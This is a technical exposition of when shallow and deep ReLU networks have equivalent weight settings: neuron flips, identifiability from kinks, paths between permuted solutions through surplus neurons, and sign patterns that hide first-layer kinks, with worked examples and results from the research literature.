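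In a network with only two neurons, both formulas still work, but no continuous path of solutions joins them. Every solution along such a path would need kinks at 0 and 1, but a neuron can only reverse direction if its incoming weight passes through zero, which would remove its kink.

### Flips that give separate solutions

Reversing a neuron in this way is a *flip*. Since aσ(u) = aσ(−u) + au, flipping a neuron leaves behind the linear function au. Several neurons can flip together if their leftover linear functions add up to a constant, which happens exactly when their vectors a_m w_m add up to zero. This constant is the sum of their products a_m b_m, and it is added to the output bias. For the ramp, the products a_m w_m are 1 and −1, and the output bias rises by 1.

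Ramakrishnan gives an example with three neurons and two inputs:

σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6
= σ(2 − x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10.

All outgoing weights are 1. The incoming weights on the first line, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), add up to zero. The hidden biases add up to −4, so flipping all three neurons changes the output bias from −6 to −10. At the origin, both lines equal −6. Flipping only one or two neurons would leave a nonzero slope, so the three must flip together. As with the ramp, the flipped network is a separate solution. Permuting and rescaling neurons cannot produce it from the original, and no continuous path of three-neuron solutions connects the two.

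The example matters because its weights look ordinary, with no redundant neurons, no two neurons sharing a kink, and three kink lines that cross in the usual way. In a 2023 lemma, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick gave conditions under which permutation and rescaling should produce all the solutions. Ramakrishnan's weights satisfy those conditions but still have a second solution. Ramakrishnan concludes that the conditions at best rule out other solutions close by.

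The flipped neurons can be just part of the layer. In one example from Petzka and colleagues, three of four neurons flip and the fourth is only rescaled.

### Why a kink determines its neuron

A neuron with p inputs has its kink where w·x + b = 0. The kink is a point for one input, a line for two, and in general a *hyperplane*, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space.

Suppose first that no two neurons share a kink and none is constant or disconnected. Then the kink of neuron m contains a point that lies on no other kink. In a small enough ball around this point, every other neuron is either switched off or linear, so crossing the kink to the side where neuron m fires changes the slope of f by exactly a_m w_m.

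Stock and Gribonval use this jump to recover the neuron from the function. The points where the slope jumps form the hyperplane, which determines (w_m, b_m) up to a nonzero factor. Any other network of the same width that computes f must have a neuron for each kink, and since there are M kinks and M neurons, it has exactly one for each. If that neuron's incoming weights are λw_m, its outgoing weight must be a_m/|λ| to produce a jump of the same size. The neuron is therefore a rescaled copy of the original, and is also flipped if λ is negative.

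Each neuron is therefore known except for its direction. If we set the two networks equal and cancel the neurons that point the same way in both, only the linear functions from the flips remain. These must add up to a constant, which is the condition for a joint flip.

The same jump determines which linear relations are possible. Suppose k₁h₁ + … + k_M h_M + k₀ = 0 everywhere and the neurons all have different kinks. The left side has no kink, so the jump k_m w_m at neuron m's hyperplane must be zero, which makes every k_m zero. Petzka and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version, in which any nonzero linear function can replace the constant. Apart from constant neurons, every relation therefore involves neurons that share a kink, and two such neurons are either copies or opposites.

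Shared kinks also make the full classification harder. Petzka and colleagues deal with them by reducing each network to a standard form. They delete constant and disconnected neurons, merge copies, and replace each opposite pair with one neuron plus a linear function. These linear functions add up to a single one, which one opposite pair can compute. Two reduced networks compute the same function exactly when permutations, rescalings and flips turn one into the other, with the linear part adjusted to compensate for the flips. The theorem also holds for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a fixed factor instead of setting them to zero. The proof relies on inputs from the whole space, so it does not carry over to deeper layers, whose inputs are never negative.

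Ramakrishnan subtracts one network from another that computes the same function, which gives a network of twice the width that computes zero. After merging copies and removing neurons that are constant or disconnected, the only neurons that can remain are opposite pairs. Any other neuron would leave a kink, and the zero function has none. The identity σ(u) − σ(−u) = u is therefore the only source of additional solutions besides the three immediate cases. For networks with several outputs, the same test applies to each output separately.

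### Counting the relations

The number of independent relations follows from the same facts. Take M neurons, none of them constant, and let K be the number of different kinks. Some kinks may have neurons firing on both sides. Collect the linear functions u that belong to these two-sided kinks, add the constant 1, and let R be the number of linearly independent functions in the collection. The neuron outputs and the constant 1 together span a space of dimension K + R: one dimension for each kink, and R for the functions without a kink. They are M + 1 functions in all, so the number of independent relations is

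M + 1 − K − R.

| Neurons | M | K | R | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x), σ(2x) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| σ(x), σ(−x) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| σ(x), σ(−x), σ(x − 1), σ(1 − x) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| opposite pairs for x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| opposite pairs for x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The fourth row is an example from Petzka and colleagues, a six-neuron network that outputs zero everywhere even though each neuron is active on a different region. With p inputs, R is at most p + 1, so more than p opposite pairs with different kinks always produce a relation.

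The last row shows that a network can have a surplus neuron without a relation. Its six neurons, all with outgoing weight 1, compute |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃|. Five neurons are enough for this function, because |x| = 2σ(x) − x. With s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃,

|x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| = 2σ(x₁) + 2σ(x₂) + 2σ(x₃) + σ(−s) − σ(s).

But the six-neuron solution cannot change gradually into the five-neuron one while computing the same function. All six kinks are visible in that function, so each must stay where it is. With no linear dependence between the neurons, the outgoing weights are also fixed, except for rescaling. Reaching the five-neuron solution therefore requires a jump to different incoming weights.

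### How exceptional the extra solutions are

All these cases depend on exact coincidences between weights. Ramakrishnan lists conditions that exclude them for a network with one output:

- No outgoing weight is zero.
- No two neurons have proportional incoming weights and biases, with either sign.
- The vectors a_m w_m never cancel when each is multiplied by 1, −1 or 0, unless all the multipliers are 0.

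Weights that meet these conditions are identifiable. There are finitely many conditions, and each fails only where certain polynomials in the weights are zero, so the weights that meet all of them form an open and dense set. Weights drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution belong to this set with probability 1. Ramakrishnan proves the same density result for networks with several outputs. The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of neurons. For ten neurons, the third condition covers 29,524 combinations.

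The conditions are stricter than necessary. The function σ(x) + σ(x − 1) fails the third one, because its two products a_m w_m are both 1 and 1 − 1 = 0, but its weights are identifiable. A flip would need the products to add up to zero, and here both are positive. Stock and Gribonval give an exact criterion for a related property, that the function's values on some bounded region determine the weights up to permutation and rescaling. The criterion is that there are no copies or opposites and no group of neurons has vectors a_m w_m that add up to zero. The weights of |x| fail this criterion although they are identifiable from the whole line, because the network 2σ(x) + σ(1 − x) − 1 also computes |x| on inputs between −1 and 1.

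With only one input, the density result also depends on having biases, because without them all kinks are at zero.

Exact redundancy is therefore exceptional among arbitrary weights, but if the target function needs fewer than M neurons, every exact solution at width M belongs to the exceptional set. This is because weights that meet the conditions produce M different visible kinks, one per neuron, and a function that fewer neurons can compute has fewer than M kinks. For example, 6σ(x) has only one kink, so all of its two-neuron solutions belong to the exceptional set.

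Near the exceptional set, the flat directions remain approximately flat. For example, the neurons σ(x) and σ(x − 0.01) have linearly independent outputs, but raising one outgoing weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the network's output by at most 0.01 at any input. Petzka and colleagues expect exact coincidences to matter little in practice, but say that approximate ones may still have effects.

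## How does one surplus neuron connect separate solutions?

At the smallest width that can compute a function, reordering the neurons gives separate solutions, with no continuous path of solutions between them. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer joins them into one connected set. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* for networks of any depth with smooth activation functions, assuming that the smallest network that fits the data has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons. For three hidden layers of 16 neurons, three extra neurons join about 9.2 × 10³⁹ solutions.

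### Swapping two neurons through a third

The same construction works for ReLU. Take the target

f(x) = 2σ(x) + 3σ(x − 1).

In a two-neuron network, one neuron must have its kink at 0 and the other at 1, so the two cannot gradually trade places.

Now add an idle neuron, one whose outgoing weight is zero. Its incoming weight and bias are arbitrary, say 2 and 1. Seven straight moves swap the first two neurons:

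| Move | Neuron 1 (w, b, a) | Neuron 2 (w, b, a) | Neuron 3 (w, b, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 2) | (1, −1, 3) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 1. Neuron 3 takes on the incoming weights of neuron 1 | (1, 0, 2) | (1, −1, 3) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2. Outgoing weight passes from neuron 1 to neuron 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 3) | (1, 0, 2) |
| 3. Neuron 1 takes on the incoming weights of neuron 2 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 3) | (1, 0, 2) |
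| 4. Outgoing weight passes from neuron 2 to neuron 1 | (1, −1, 3) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |
| 5. Neuron 2 takes on the incoming weights of neuron 3 | (1, −1, 3) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |
| 6. Outgoing weight passes from neuron 3 to neuron 2 | (1, −1, 3) | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 7. Neuron 3 returns to its old incoming weights | (1, −1, 3) | (1, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 0) |

In the odd-numbered moves, the neuron that changes has outgoing weight zero, so the change does not affect the output. In the even-numbered moves, outgoing weight shifts between two copies of a neuron, and their total stays the same. Halfway through move 2, for instance, the network computes σ(x) + 3σ(x − 1) + σ(x). The network therefore computes the same function along the whole path.

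In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) makes the same exchange in tanh networks with one hidden layer. The swap takes nine segments there because each freed neuron returns to zero before its next use. The paper also proves that if such a network has any surplus neuron, all the weights that compute its function form one connected set. If at least half of the neurons are surplus, seven segments can link any two of these solutions, however many neurons have to change places, because the surplus neurons can hold all the others at once.

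### Counting the pieces

Şimşek and colleagues describe the connected set exactly for networks with one hidden layer. Every neuron in the wider network either copies an original neuron or belongs to a group that contributes nothing to the output. The outgoing weights of all copies of a neuron add up to the original's. In a group that contributes nothing, the neurons share the same incoming weights, which can take any value, and their outgoing weights add up to zero. An idle neuron is a group of one, so its outgoing weights are zero.

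Once the roles are fixed, the weights only have to satisfy linear equations. The solutions with those roles therefore form an *affine subspace*, a flat set such as a line or a plane that need not pass through the origin.

Suppose a network of width 3 contains two original neurons, A and B, and a third that is either idle or a copy of one of them. The roles A, B and idle have 3! = 6 possible orders, while A, A, B and A, B, B have 3 each, which gives 12 subspaces. For three original neurons in width 4, there are 4! = 24 subspaces with an idle neuron and 3 × 12 = 36 with a copy, or 60 in all. In general, r original neurons in a network of width r + 1 give (r + 2)!/2 subspaces.

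Two subspaces meet where an idle neuron has the same incoming weights as an active one. At width 3, each of the 12 subspaces meets exactly two others, so they form a ring. The path in the table starts in (A, B, idle) and goes halfway around the ring to (B, A, idle). At width 4 there are more routes because each subspace with an idle neuron meets three subspaces with a copy.

The subspaces do not all have the same dimension. Let d_in be the number of incoming weights per neuron, including the bias, and d_out the number of outputs. An idle neuron leaves d_in weights free, and an extra copy leaves d_out free. With h surplus neurons, every subspace has dimension at least

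h × min(d_in, d_out).

For one output and one surplus neuron, the bound is 1, which is exactly the dimension of the subspaces with an extra copy.

### Critical points inherited from narrower networks

Copying neurons also produces points that do not fit the data. Suppose a network too narrow to fit the data has reached a *critical point*, where every derivative of the loss is zero. We can split one of its neurons into copies with the same incoming weights, giving each copy a share ρ of the outgoing weight. The derivative with respect to a copy's outgoing weight is the same as the original neuron's, and the derivatives with respect to its incoming weights are ρ times the original's. All of them are still zero, so the wider network has a critical point with the same loss. Adding an idle neuron usually would not preserve the critical point, because raising its outgoing weight could reduce the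 loss.

Many of these inherited points are *saddles*, critical points from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If the narrow network is at a saddle where the loss curves downward in some direction, every point inherited from it has such a direction too. Şimşek and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Fukumizu and colleagues that points inherited from a local minimum can include both saddles and local minima.

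Each neuron in the wider network is assigned to copy one neuron from the narrower network, and every original neuron must have at least one copy. Each critical point of the narrower network gives one subspace for every such assignment. Widening a network from 3 neurons to 5, for example, gives 3⁵ − 3 × 2⁵ + 3 = 150 subspaces for each critical point.

These inherited subspaces can outnumber the solution subspaces when the surplus is small. Let r be the smallest width that fits the data. With one surplus neuron and large r, each critical point of a network of width r − 1 gives about r/4 times as many subspaces as there are solution subspaces. At r = 30 the exact ratio is 6.6, and with three hidden layers of this size it is cubed, to about 290. When the surplus is large, the solution subspaces outnumber the inherited ones, provided that the narrower networks do not have too many distinct critical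 points. Under that condition, the ratio of all inherited subspaces to solution subspaces at width m is at most ((r − 1)/r)^m.

Şimşek and colleagues compared the two regimes by training student networks to match a teacher network with two inputs and four sigmoid neurons. The students learned the teacher's outputs at 1,681 grid points, starting from 50 random initializations. Students with 5 neurons reached zero loss from only some of the initializations, while students with 45 neurons reached it from all of them. The researchers found the same pattern with a teacher that had three hidden layers of four neurons each.

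The counts fit the result for width 45, where the bound on the ratio is 0.75⁴⁵, or about 2 in a million. They explain much less at width 5, where the formulas give 360 solution subspaces and only 150 subspaces for each critical point of a three-neuron network. The inherited subspaces therefore outnumber the solution subspaces only if the narrower networks have several distinct critical points. The number of subspaces also does not determine how many starting points lead to each one, and at least some of the failed students ended in local minima, not at saddles.

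### Where ReLU differs

Şimşek and colleagues exclude ReLU from their theorem because rescaling adds further solutions. However, the path between permuted solutions doesn't require a smooth activation function, so it also connects them in ReLU networks. Rescaling adds one dimension for each active neuron and makes the flat pieces of the solution set curved. For the target 2σ(x) + 3σ(x − 1) at width 3, the pieces with an idle neuron grow from two dimensions to four, and those with an extra copy grow from one to four.

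More importantly, for ReLU this connected set need not contain every solution. Şimşek and colleagues prove that it does for a class of smooth activation functions, if the data cover the whole input space. The function must be nonzero at zero and have infinitely many nonzero even derivatives and infinitely many nonzero odd derivatives there. They tested one such function by training 50 ten-neuron students on a four-neuron teacher. All 50 fitted the teacher, and each of their 500 neurons had one of the two roles, with only 34 neurons idle on their own.

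Softplus, ln(1 + eᵘ), a smooth approximation to ReLU, also fails the condition because it satisfies softplus(u) − softplus(−u) = u, the same identity that makes joint flips possible for ReLU. Smoothing the kink therefore does not remove the additional solutions.

For ReLU, some of them appear as soon as the target 2σ(x) + 3σ(x − 1) has a third neuron and an output bias. The target also equals

5σ(x) − 3σ(−x) + 3σ(1 − x) − 3.

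At x = ½ this is 2½ − 0 + 1½ − 3 = 1, as it should be. The neuron with its kink at 1 has flipped, and a pair of opposite neurons with kinks at 0 offsets the resulting linear change in the output. None of the three neurons is idle or a copy, and their outputs satisfy no linear relation. The weights can therefore change only by rescaling, so no path of three-neuron solutions leads back to the original formula.

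Flipping the neuron at 0 instead gives another such formula, 2σ(−x) + 5σ(x − 1) − 2σ(1 − x) + 2. Each formula allows 3! = 6 orders of its neurons, which makes 12 new pieces. The number of separate pieces in the fiber therefore goes up before it comes down:

| Hidden width | Separate pieces in the fiber of 2σ(x) + 3σ(x − 1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2, one for each order |
| 3 | 13: one that contains both orders, and 12 new ones |
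| 4 | 1 |

A network of width 4 can have two neurons at each kink, one active on each side. The linear relation between σ(x), σ(−x), σ(x − 1) and σ(1 − x) then gives a continuous path from each of the new formulas to the original one.

Some ReLU functions have flipped solutions even at the smallest width. Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*, show that if n neurons can compute a function with n kinks, their solutions form n! separate pieces for each choice of neuron directions that gives the function. The ramp σ(x) − σ(x − 1) has two such choices, so its two-neuron solutions form 2! × 2 = 4 pieces. A third neuron connects the different orderings, leaving one piece for each choice of directions, and a fourth connects those two pieces. In a tanh network, a single surplus neuron would connect both the orderings and the directions, because a tanh(u)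 = −a tanh(−u), so a neuron can flip without changing its output.

### When only the training loss has to stay low

The paths so far preserve the function on every input. If only the outputs on N training inputs matter, a neuron can be surplus on those inputs even when the full function cannot be computed without it. The activation matrix has N rows, one per training input, so the columns of any N + 1 neurons are linearly dependent. Shifting the outgoing weights along this dependence can bring one neuron's outgoing weights to zero without changing any training output. That neuron can then be used in the same exchange, although the outputs on other inputs may change.

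Nguyen (2021) uses this idea in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* to prove that every *sublevel set*, the set of all weights whose loss is at or below a given value, is connected if the first hidden layer has at least N + 1 neurons. A path then joins any two networks without the loss exceeding the higher of their two losses. In particular, a path of exact fits joins any two exact fits.

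Without the surplus neuron, separate solutions may not be connected. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has N neurons, and the N target vectors are linearly independent. Then the activation matrix is square and invertible at every exact fit, so its determinant is not zero. Swapping two neurons swaps two columns of the matrix, which reverses the sign of the determinant. Any continuous path between the two orders must therefore pass through weights where the determinant is zero, and those weights cannot fit the data exactly. This argument requires at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, so it does not apply to a network with several hidden neurons and a single output.

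For deeper networks, the theorem assumes that the layers after the first get steadily narrower and that the activation function is strictly increasing or decreasing and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU meets the activation condition, but ReLU does not. With one hidden layer, the proof also works for ReLU because only a linear layer follows. For deep ReLU networks, *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) gives a separate condition that every hidden layer have at least 2N neurons. For 1,000 training examples, that means 2,000 neurons in every hidden layer, compared with 1,001 in the first layer alone for leaky ReLU. Both conditions are sufficient, and a narrower network may still have connected sublevel sets.

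Surplus neurons do not always connect separate solutions. Şimşek and colleagues point to a finite dataset, constructed by Kuditipudi and colleagues in 2019, for which a ReLU network with more neurons than the target function needs still has disconnected global minima.

An approximate version of connectivity does not require comparing the width with the number of examples. In *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, Freeman and Bruna (2016) study the expected loss over the whole data distribution. They first describe a two-neuron ReLU network that fits data from two narrow clusters almost perfectly. Any path that swaps the two neurons must pass through a point where their incoming weights are parallel, and the expected loss at that point is at least ½.

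They then prove that such barriers shrink as a one-hidden-layer network gets wider. If two networks both have loss at most λ, there is a path between them along which the loss never exceeds the larger of λ and a number ε. As the width M grows, ε falls at least as fast as M^(−1/p), where p is the number of inputs. This bound shrinks slowly when there are many inputs. With ten inputs, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many neurons. Their loss also includes a weight penalty, and this penalty would not stay constant along the exact exchange path.

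Freeman and Bruna looked for low-loss paths between separately trained networks. They inserted intermediate networks and trained them until the loss on every straight segment stayed below a threshold. They tested several architectures and found paths for handwritten digits, small color images and next-word prediction, failing only on an example they had built to be disconnected. As they lowered the threshold, the paths became longer relative to the straight-line distance. Low loss all along a path does not mean that the function stays the same.

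### What gradient flow can cross

The gradient is zero everywhere on a path of exact solutions, so training does not move the weights along it. Gradient flow also conserves the difference D = |w|² + b² − |a|² for each neuron, which can prevent it from crossing between regions of the weight space.

In *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) study the set of all weights with given values of D, whether or not those weights fit the data. Gradient flow on a loss without a weight penalty stays in this set. For a fully connected network with biases and at least two neurons in each hidden layer, the set is always connected when there are two or more outputs. With one output, it is connected exactly when D is zero or positive for every neuron in the last hidden layer.

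A neuron with negative D can never have outgoing weight zero, since a² = |w|² + b² − D is always positive, so its outgoing weight keeps its sign throughout training. For example, a single neuron aσ(wx) that starts at (w, a) = (1, −2) has D = −3, so a² is always at least 3 and a can never become positive. Gradient flow cannot reach 6σ(x) from this starting point, whatever the training data. Nurisso and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network with three hidden neurons. Training failed to reach the target when one initial weight was 1 and succeeded when it was √3. Their theorem gives a threshold of √2.

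They also locate the *singularities* of the set, the points where it has no well-defined tangent space. At these points, a group of neurons is cut off from the rest of the network, with zero weights on every connection into and out of the group. The idle neurons in the exchange path are not cut off, because they keep nonzero incoming weights. For a single neuron to be cut off, D must be exactly zero, which has probability zero under the usual random initializations. Even when the set has singularities, gradient flow that starts elsewhere cannot reach them in finite time. In a test on breast cancer data, ordinary training left all 20 hidden neurons connected, while a penalty designed to favor singularities cut off about 18 of them.

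## Can deep networks have flat directions without any surplus neuron?

Two neurons in a row are enough to produce one. For every c ≥ 0,

σ(σ(x + b) − c) = σ(x + b − c).

If c ≥ 0, then σ(σ(x + b) − c) = σ(x + b − c). When x + b is positive, the inner ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the two sides agree. When x + b is negative, the inner neuron outputs 0 and both sides are 0. The function depends only on b − c, so increasing b and c by the same amount doesn't change it. For example, b = 0, c = 1 and b = 4, c = 5 both give σ(x − 1).

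This direction is exactly flat, although neither neuron is idle or a copy of the other. Neither is redundant, because removing either would leave an empty layer, and the network could then compute only a constant. The direction is flat because the outer neuron is off on both sides of the inner neuron's kink at x = −b, so the kink does not appear in the output. The flat direction ends at c = 0, because when c is negative the outer neuron is always on and the inner kink appears in the output.

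### Kinks that the next layer hides

The same thing can happen in wider layers. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_M h_M + e,

where h₁, …, h_M are the outputs of the first hidden layer. Suppose also that v₁ is positive while e and all the other weights are negative. The outputs h_m are never negative, so everything after the first term adds up to −c for some c ≥ 0. This c depends on the input, but the identity holds for each input separately:

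σ(v₁σ(u₁) − c) = σ(v₁u₁ − c), with u₁ = w₁·x + b₁.

The second-layer neuron therefore returns the same output as if the first-layer neuron had no ReLU, and that neuron's kink is invisible.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues say that the second layer *hides* a first-layer kink when every second-layer neuron has this sign pattern, with the same first-layer neuron as its only positive input. The hidden kink can then move. Raise b₁ by t, and lower each second-layer bias by t times that neuron's weight v₁. The function stays the same as long as no second-layer bias becomes positive. For example, the two neurons

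σ(2σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) − 4) and σ(σ(x₁) − 3σ(x₂) − 1)

return the same values on every input as

σ(2σ(x₁ + 1) − σ(x₂) − 6) and σ(σ(x₁ + 1) − 3σ(x₂) − 2).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both pairs return 1 and 0. The first-layer kink has moved from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = −1. It can move as far left as we like, but only as far right as x₁ = 1, where the second neuron's bias reaches zero.

This is one of the symmetries for which Gegenfurtner and colleagues found no conservation law. In the two-neuron network aσ(vσ(wx + b) − c), c increases by v for each unit increase in b along the flat direction, so db/dt + v dc/dt = 0 under gradient flow. If v stayed fixed, b + vc would be conserved, but training changes v too.

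If the second layer has at least two neurons, moving the hidden kink is the only extra freedom for generic weights in networks whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input. Each second-layer neuron has a stretch of its own kink parallel to the hidden one, and two parallel stretches reveal the hidden kink's direction. With a single second-layer neuron, the direction is ambiguous as well:

σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) − 1) = σ(σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(−x₂) − 1).

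At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −2, the left side is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 and the right side is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. The identity follows from replacing σ(x₂) with x₂ + σ(−x₂) and moving the linear part into the hidden neuron, whose ReLU has no effect. Each of the other M − 1 first-layer neurons can flip this way, which gives 2^(M−1) separate families.

### Signs that decide identifiability

For networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a complete test, provided that the first hidden layer has at least two neurons and no more neurons than there are inputs. For generic weights, the outputs of such a layer can take every combination of nonnegative values. The signs of a second-layer neuron's weights and bias then determine whether it ever switches on or off. Generic weights fail to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these holds:

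- Some second-layer neuron has a negative bias and only negative incoming weights.
- Some second-layer neuron has a positive bias and only positive incoming weights.
- The second layer hides a first-layer kink.

With only negative signs, a neuron never switches on, so it is redundant and all its weights are free. With only positive signs, it never switches off, so it has no kink and passes on a linear function of the first layer's outputs. Such a neuron can be indispensable and still leave a continuous family. With h₁ = σ(x₁) and h₂ = σ(x₂), take

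f(x) = σ(h₁ + h₂ + 1) + σ(3h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) − 1.

The first neuron's pre-activation is always at least 1, so the neuron outputs h₁ + h₂ + 1. Raising its bias from 1 to 5 and lowering the output bias from −1 to −5 therefore leaves f unchanged. For example, at x = (1, 1), f is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 before the change and 7 + 0 − 5 = 2 after it.

No smaller network with two hidden layers can compute f. With a single first-layer neuron, the output would depend on only one direction in the input plane, but f depends on both x₁ and x₂. With a single second-layer neuron, the output would be constant on one side of that neuron's kink. But f is constant only where x₁ and x₂ are both negative, and elsewhere it has kinks along both axes and along a third path that bends. Two first-layer neurons can produce kinks along only two straight lines, which cannot account for all of these.

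These weights are therefore minimal but not identifiable. The same is true of all nearby weights, because small changes preserve the signs. (Identifiable weights are always minimal, because if a smaller network could compute the function, padding it with idle neurons would give a second solution.) Grillo and Montúfar prove that open sets of such weights exist for every architecture with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including input and output, and at least four in the last hidden layer.

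Their construction puts two always-on neurons in the last hidden layer. Any 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity can mix these two neurons if the outgoing weights undo the mixing. This gives four dimensions, two of which come from rescaling. The biases of the two neurons add two more dimensions, as in the example above, but Grillo and Montúfar don't count them. This omission affects their proof of minimality, which compares the extra freedom with the number of dimensions lost by removing a neuron. With all four extra dimensions included, the comparison still works unless some hidden layer lies between two layers of width two.

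A single ReLU architecture can have one open set of weights that are identifiable and another of weights that are minimal but not identifiable. With polynomial activation functions, by contrast, if one generic setting of the weights is identifiable, then all generic settings are.

### Wider first layers and deeper networks

When the first hidden layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, its outputs can no longer vary independently, and the three sign patterns are not the only sources of freedom. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) describe four mechanisms, including a neuron that never switches on and a later layer that erases kinks from earlier ones, as in the examples of hiding.

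A third mechanism involves two neurons in adjacent layers that are never on together. Take one input x, the first-layer neurons h₁ = σ(x) and h₂ = σ(−x − 1), and the second-layer neuron σ(vh₁ + h₂ − 1). For any v ≤ 0, the second-layer neuron is on only when x < −2, where h₁ is zero, so changing v within this range does not affect the output. This cannot happen for generic weights when the first layer is no wider than the input, because some inputs then make h₁ positive while h₂ is large.

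The last mechanism needs a layer whose outputs lie in a flat set whenever the next neuron is on. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = σ(x) and h₂ = σ(x + 1), and a second-layer neuron computes σ(h₁ + h₂ − 5). This neuron is on only when x > 2, where h₂ = h₁ + 1. Its incoming weights and bias can therefore vary together without changing its output. For example, σ(2h₁ − 4) computes the same function of x, and a continuous path of equivalent weights and biases connects the two neurons.

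Checking a deep network two layers at a time cannot settle the question either. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks with three hidden layers in which the first and second layers are identifiable as a pair, and so are the second and third, but the full network is not. A pair of layers in isolation can receive inputs that the earlier layers never produce, and those extra inputs can determine weights that the full network leaves undetermined.

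### Reading weights from bends

Other deep networks do determine their weights, and the bends in their kinks are evidence of this. The function f above has a kink where 3h₁ − 2h₂ = 1. Below the horizontal axis, where h₂ = 0, this is the vertical line x₁ = ⅓. Above the axis, it is the slanted line 3x₁ − 2x₂ = 1. The kink bends where it crosses the axis, which is the kink of the first-layer neuron h₂. The axis stays straight at the crossing, so the bend shows which neuron belongs to the later layer.

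The connecting weight can also be worked out from the bend. The input to the later neuron has slopes (3, 0) below the axis and (3, −2) above it. The difference, (0, −2), is the connecting weight −2 times the incoming weights (0, 1) of h₂. Given enough crossings, one can recover all the connecting weights this way, up to rescaling.

In 2020 Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved the first general result of this kind. They considered networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, with at least two neurons in the input layer and in each hidden layer. For each such architecture, they found an open set of weights with no generic equivalents except those obtained by permuting and rescaling neurons.

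David Rolnick and Konrad Kording developed a reconstruction procedure in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019). It requires that the kinks of every two neurons in adjacent layers cross somewhere, and that the function changes slope across each kink near the crossing. They showed that the procedure often works in practice, and that a positive-volume set of networks has additional symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar point out that the uniqueness part of the result rules out only other weights that satisfy the same conditions, and that it leaves open on which side of its kink each neuron in the last hidden layer fires. Ramakrishnan's joint flip of three neurons shows that this last ambiguity can occur.

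Grigsby and colleagues extended the approach in 2023 to every architecture whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. They built the networks layer by layer, choosing each new layer so that its kinks cross all the kinks of the layer before. But Grillo and Montúfar found a gap in this construction. With three hidden layers of width two, for example, the last layer can be completely off near a crossing of earlier kinks. The crossing then does not affect the function the network computes, so nobody could use it to recover the weights.

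Grillo and Montúfar closed the gap in May 2026 and removed most of the restrictions on width. They proved that every architecture has an open set of identifiable weights if its input and hidden layers all have width at least two. Here identifiable has its full meaning, with no restriction on the competing weights. The proof has three parts:

1. They construct each layer with nearly parallel kinks that cut a bounded region into slices, and make the next layer's kinks cross all of them. At least one neuron in every layer is on at every point of the region, so no crossing becomes invisible.
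2. They show that any other generic weights computing the same function must have the same visible kinks, and must therefore satisfy the conditions for reconstruction too. Genericity also excludes joint flips.
3. Weights that are not generic can compute only a lower-dimensional set of functions. Removing the weights that share one of those functions still leaves an open set.

The second part fails without genericity, because it may then be impossible to tell from a function's kinks which layer each one comes from. Grillo and Montúfar give the example min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)), which has three kinks that meet at one point. For each kink, there is a network that computes this function with that kink coming from the first layer and the other two from the second.

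### Counting the dimensions of an architecture

The theorem also gives the functional dimension of these architectures, which is the greatest rank that J can reach. It equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because rescaling removes one dimension for each hidden neuron.

A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters: 2 × 3 incoming weights, 3 hidden biases, 3 outgoing weights and 1 output bias. Its functional dimension is 13 − 3 = 10. Two numbers locate each of the three kink lines and one gives its change of slope, which makes nine, and the output bias is the tenth. The rank of J never exceeds 10, however many training inputs there are, so at least three independent directions are always flat to first order. Adding a second hidden layer of three neurons raises the count to 25 parameters and 6 hidden neurons, for a functional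 dimension of 19.

The rank at particular weights can be lower than this maximum, as it is for f above. The architecture has 15 parameters and 4 hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is 11, but the free bias of the always-on neuron reduces the rank at f's weights to at most 10.

Layers of width one are outside the theorem. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such layers have no identifiable weights at all. The smallest deep network, aσ(vσ(wx + b) + e) + d, confirms this. If v is positive and e negative, the inner kink can move. If both are positive, the outer neuron is always on, and e can change along with d. If both are negative, the outer neuron is always off. If v is negative and e positive, the function is a ramp between two flat levels, and every ramp has two formulas, as in

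σ(1 − σ(x)) = 1 − σ(1 − σ(1 − x)).

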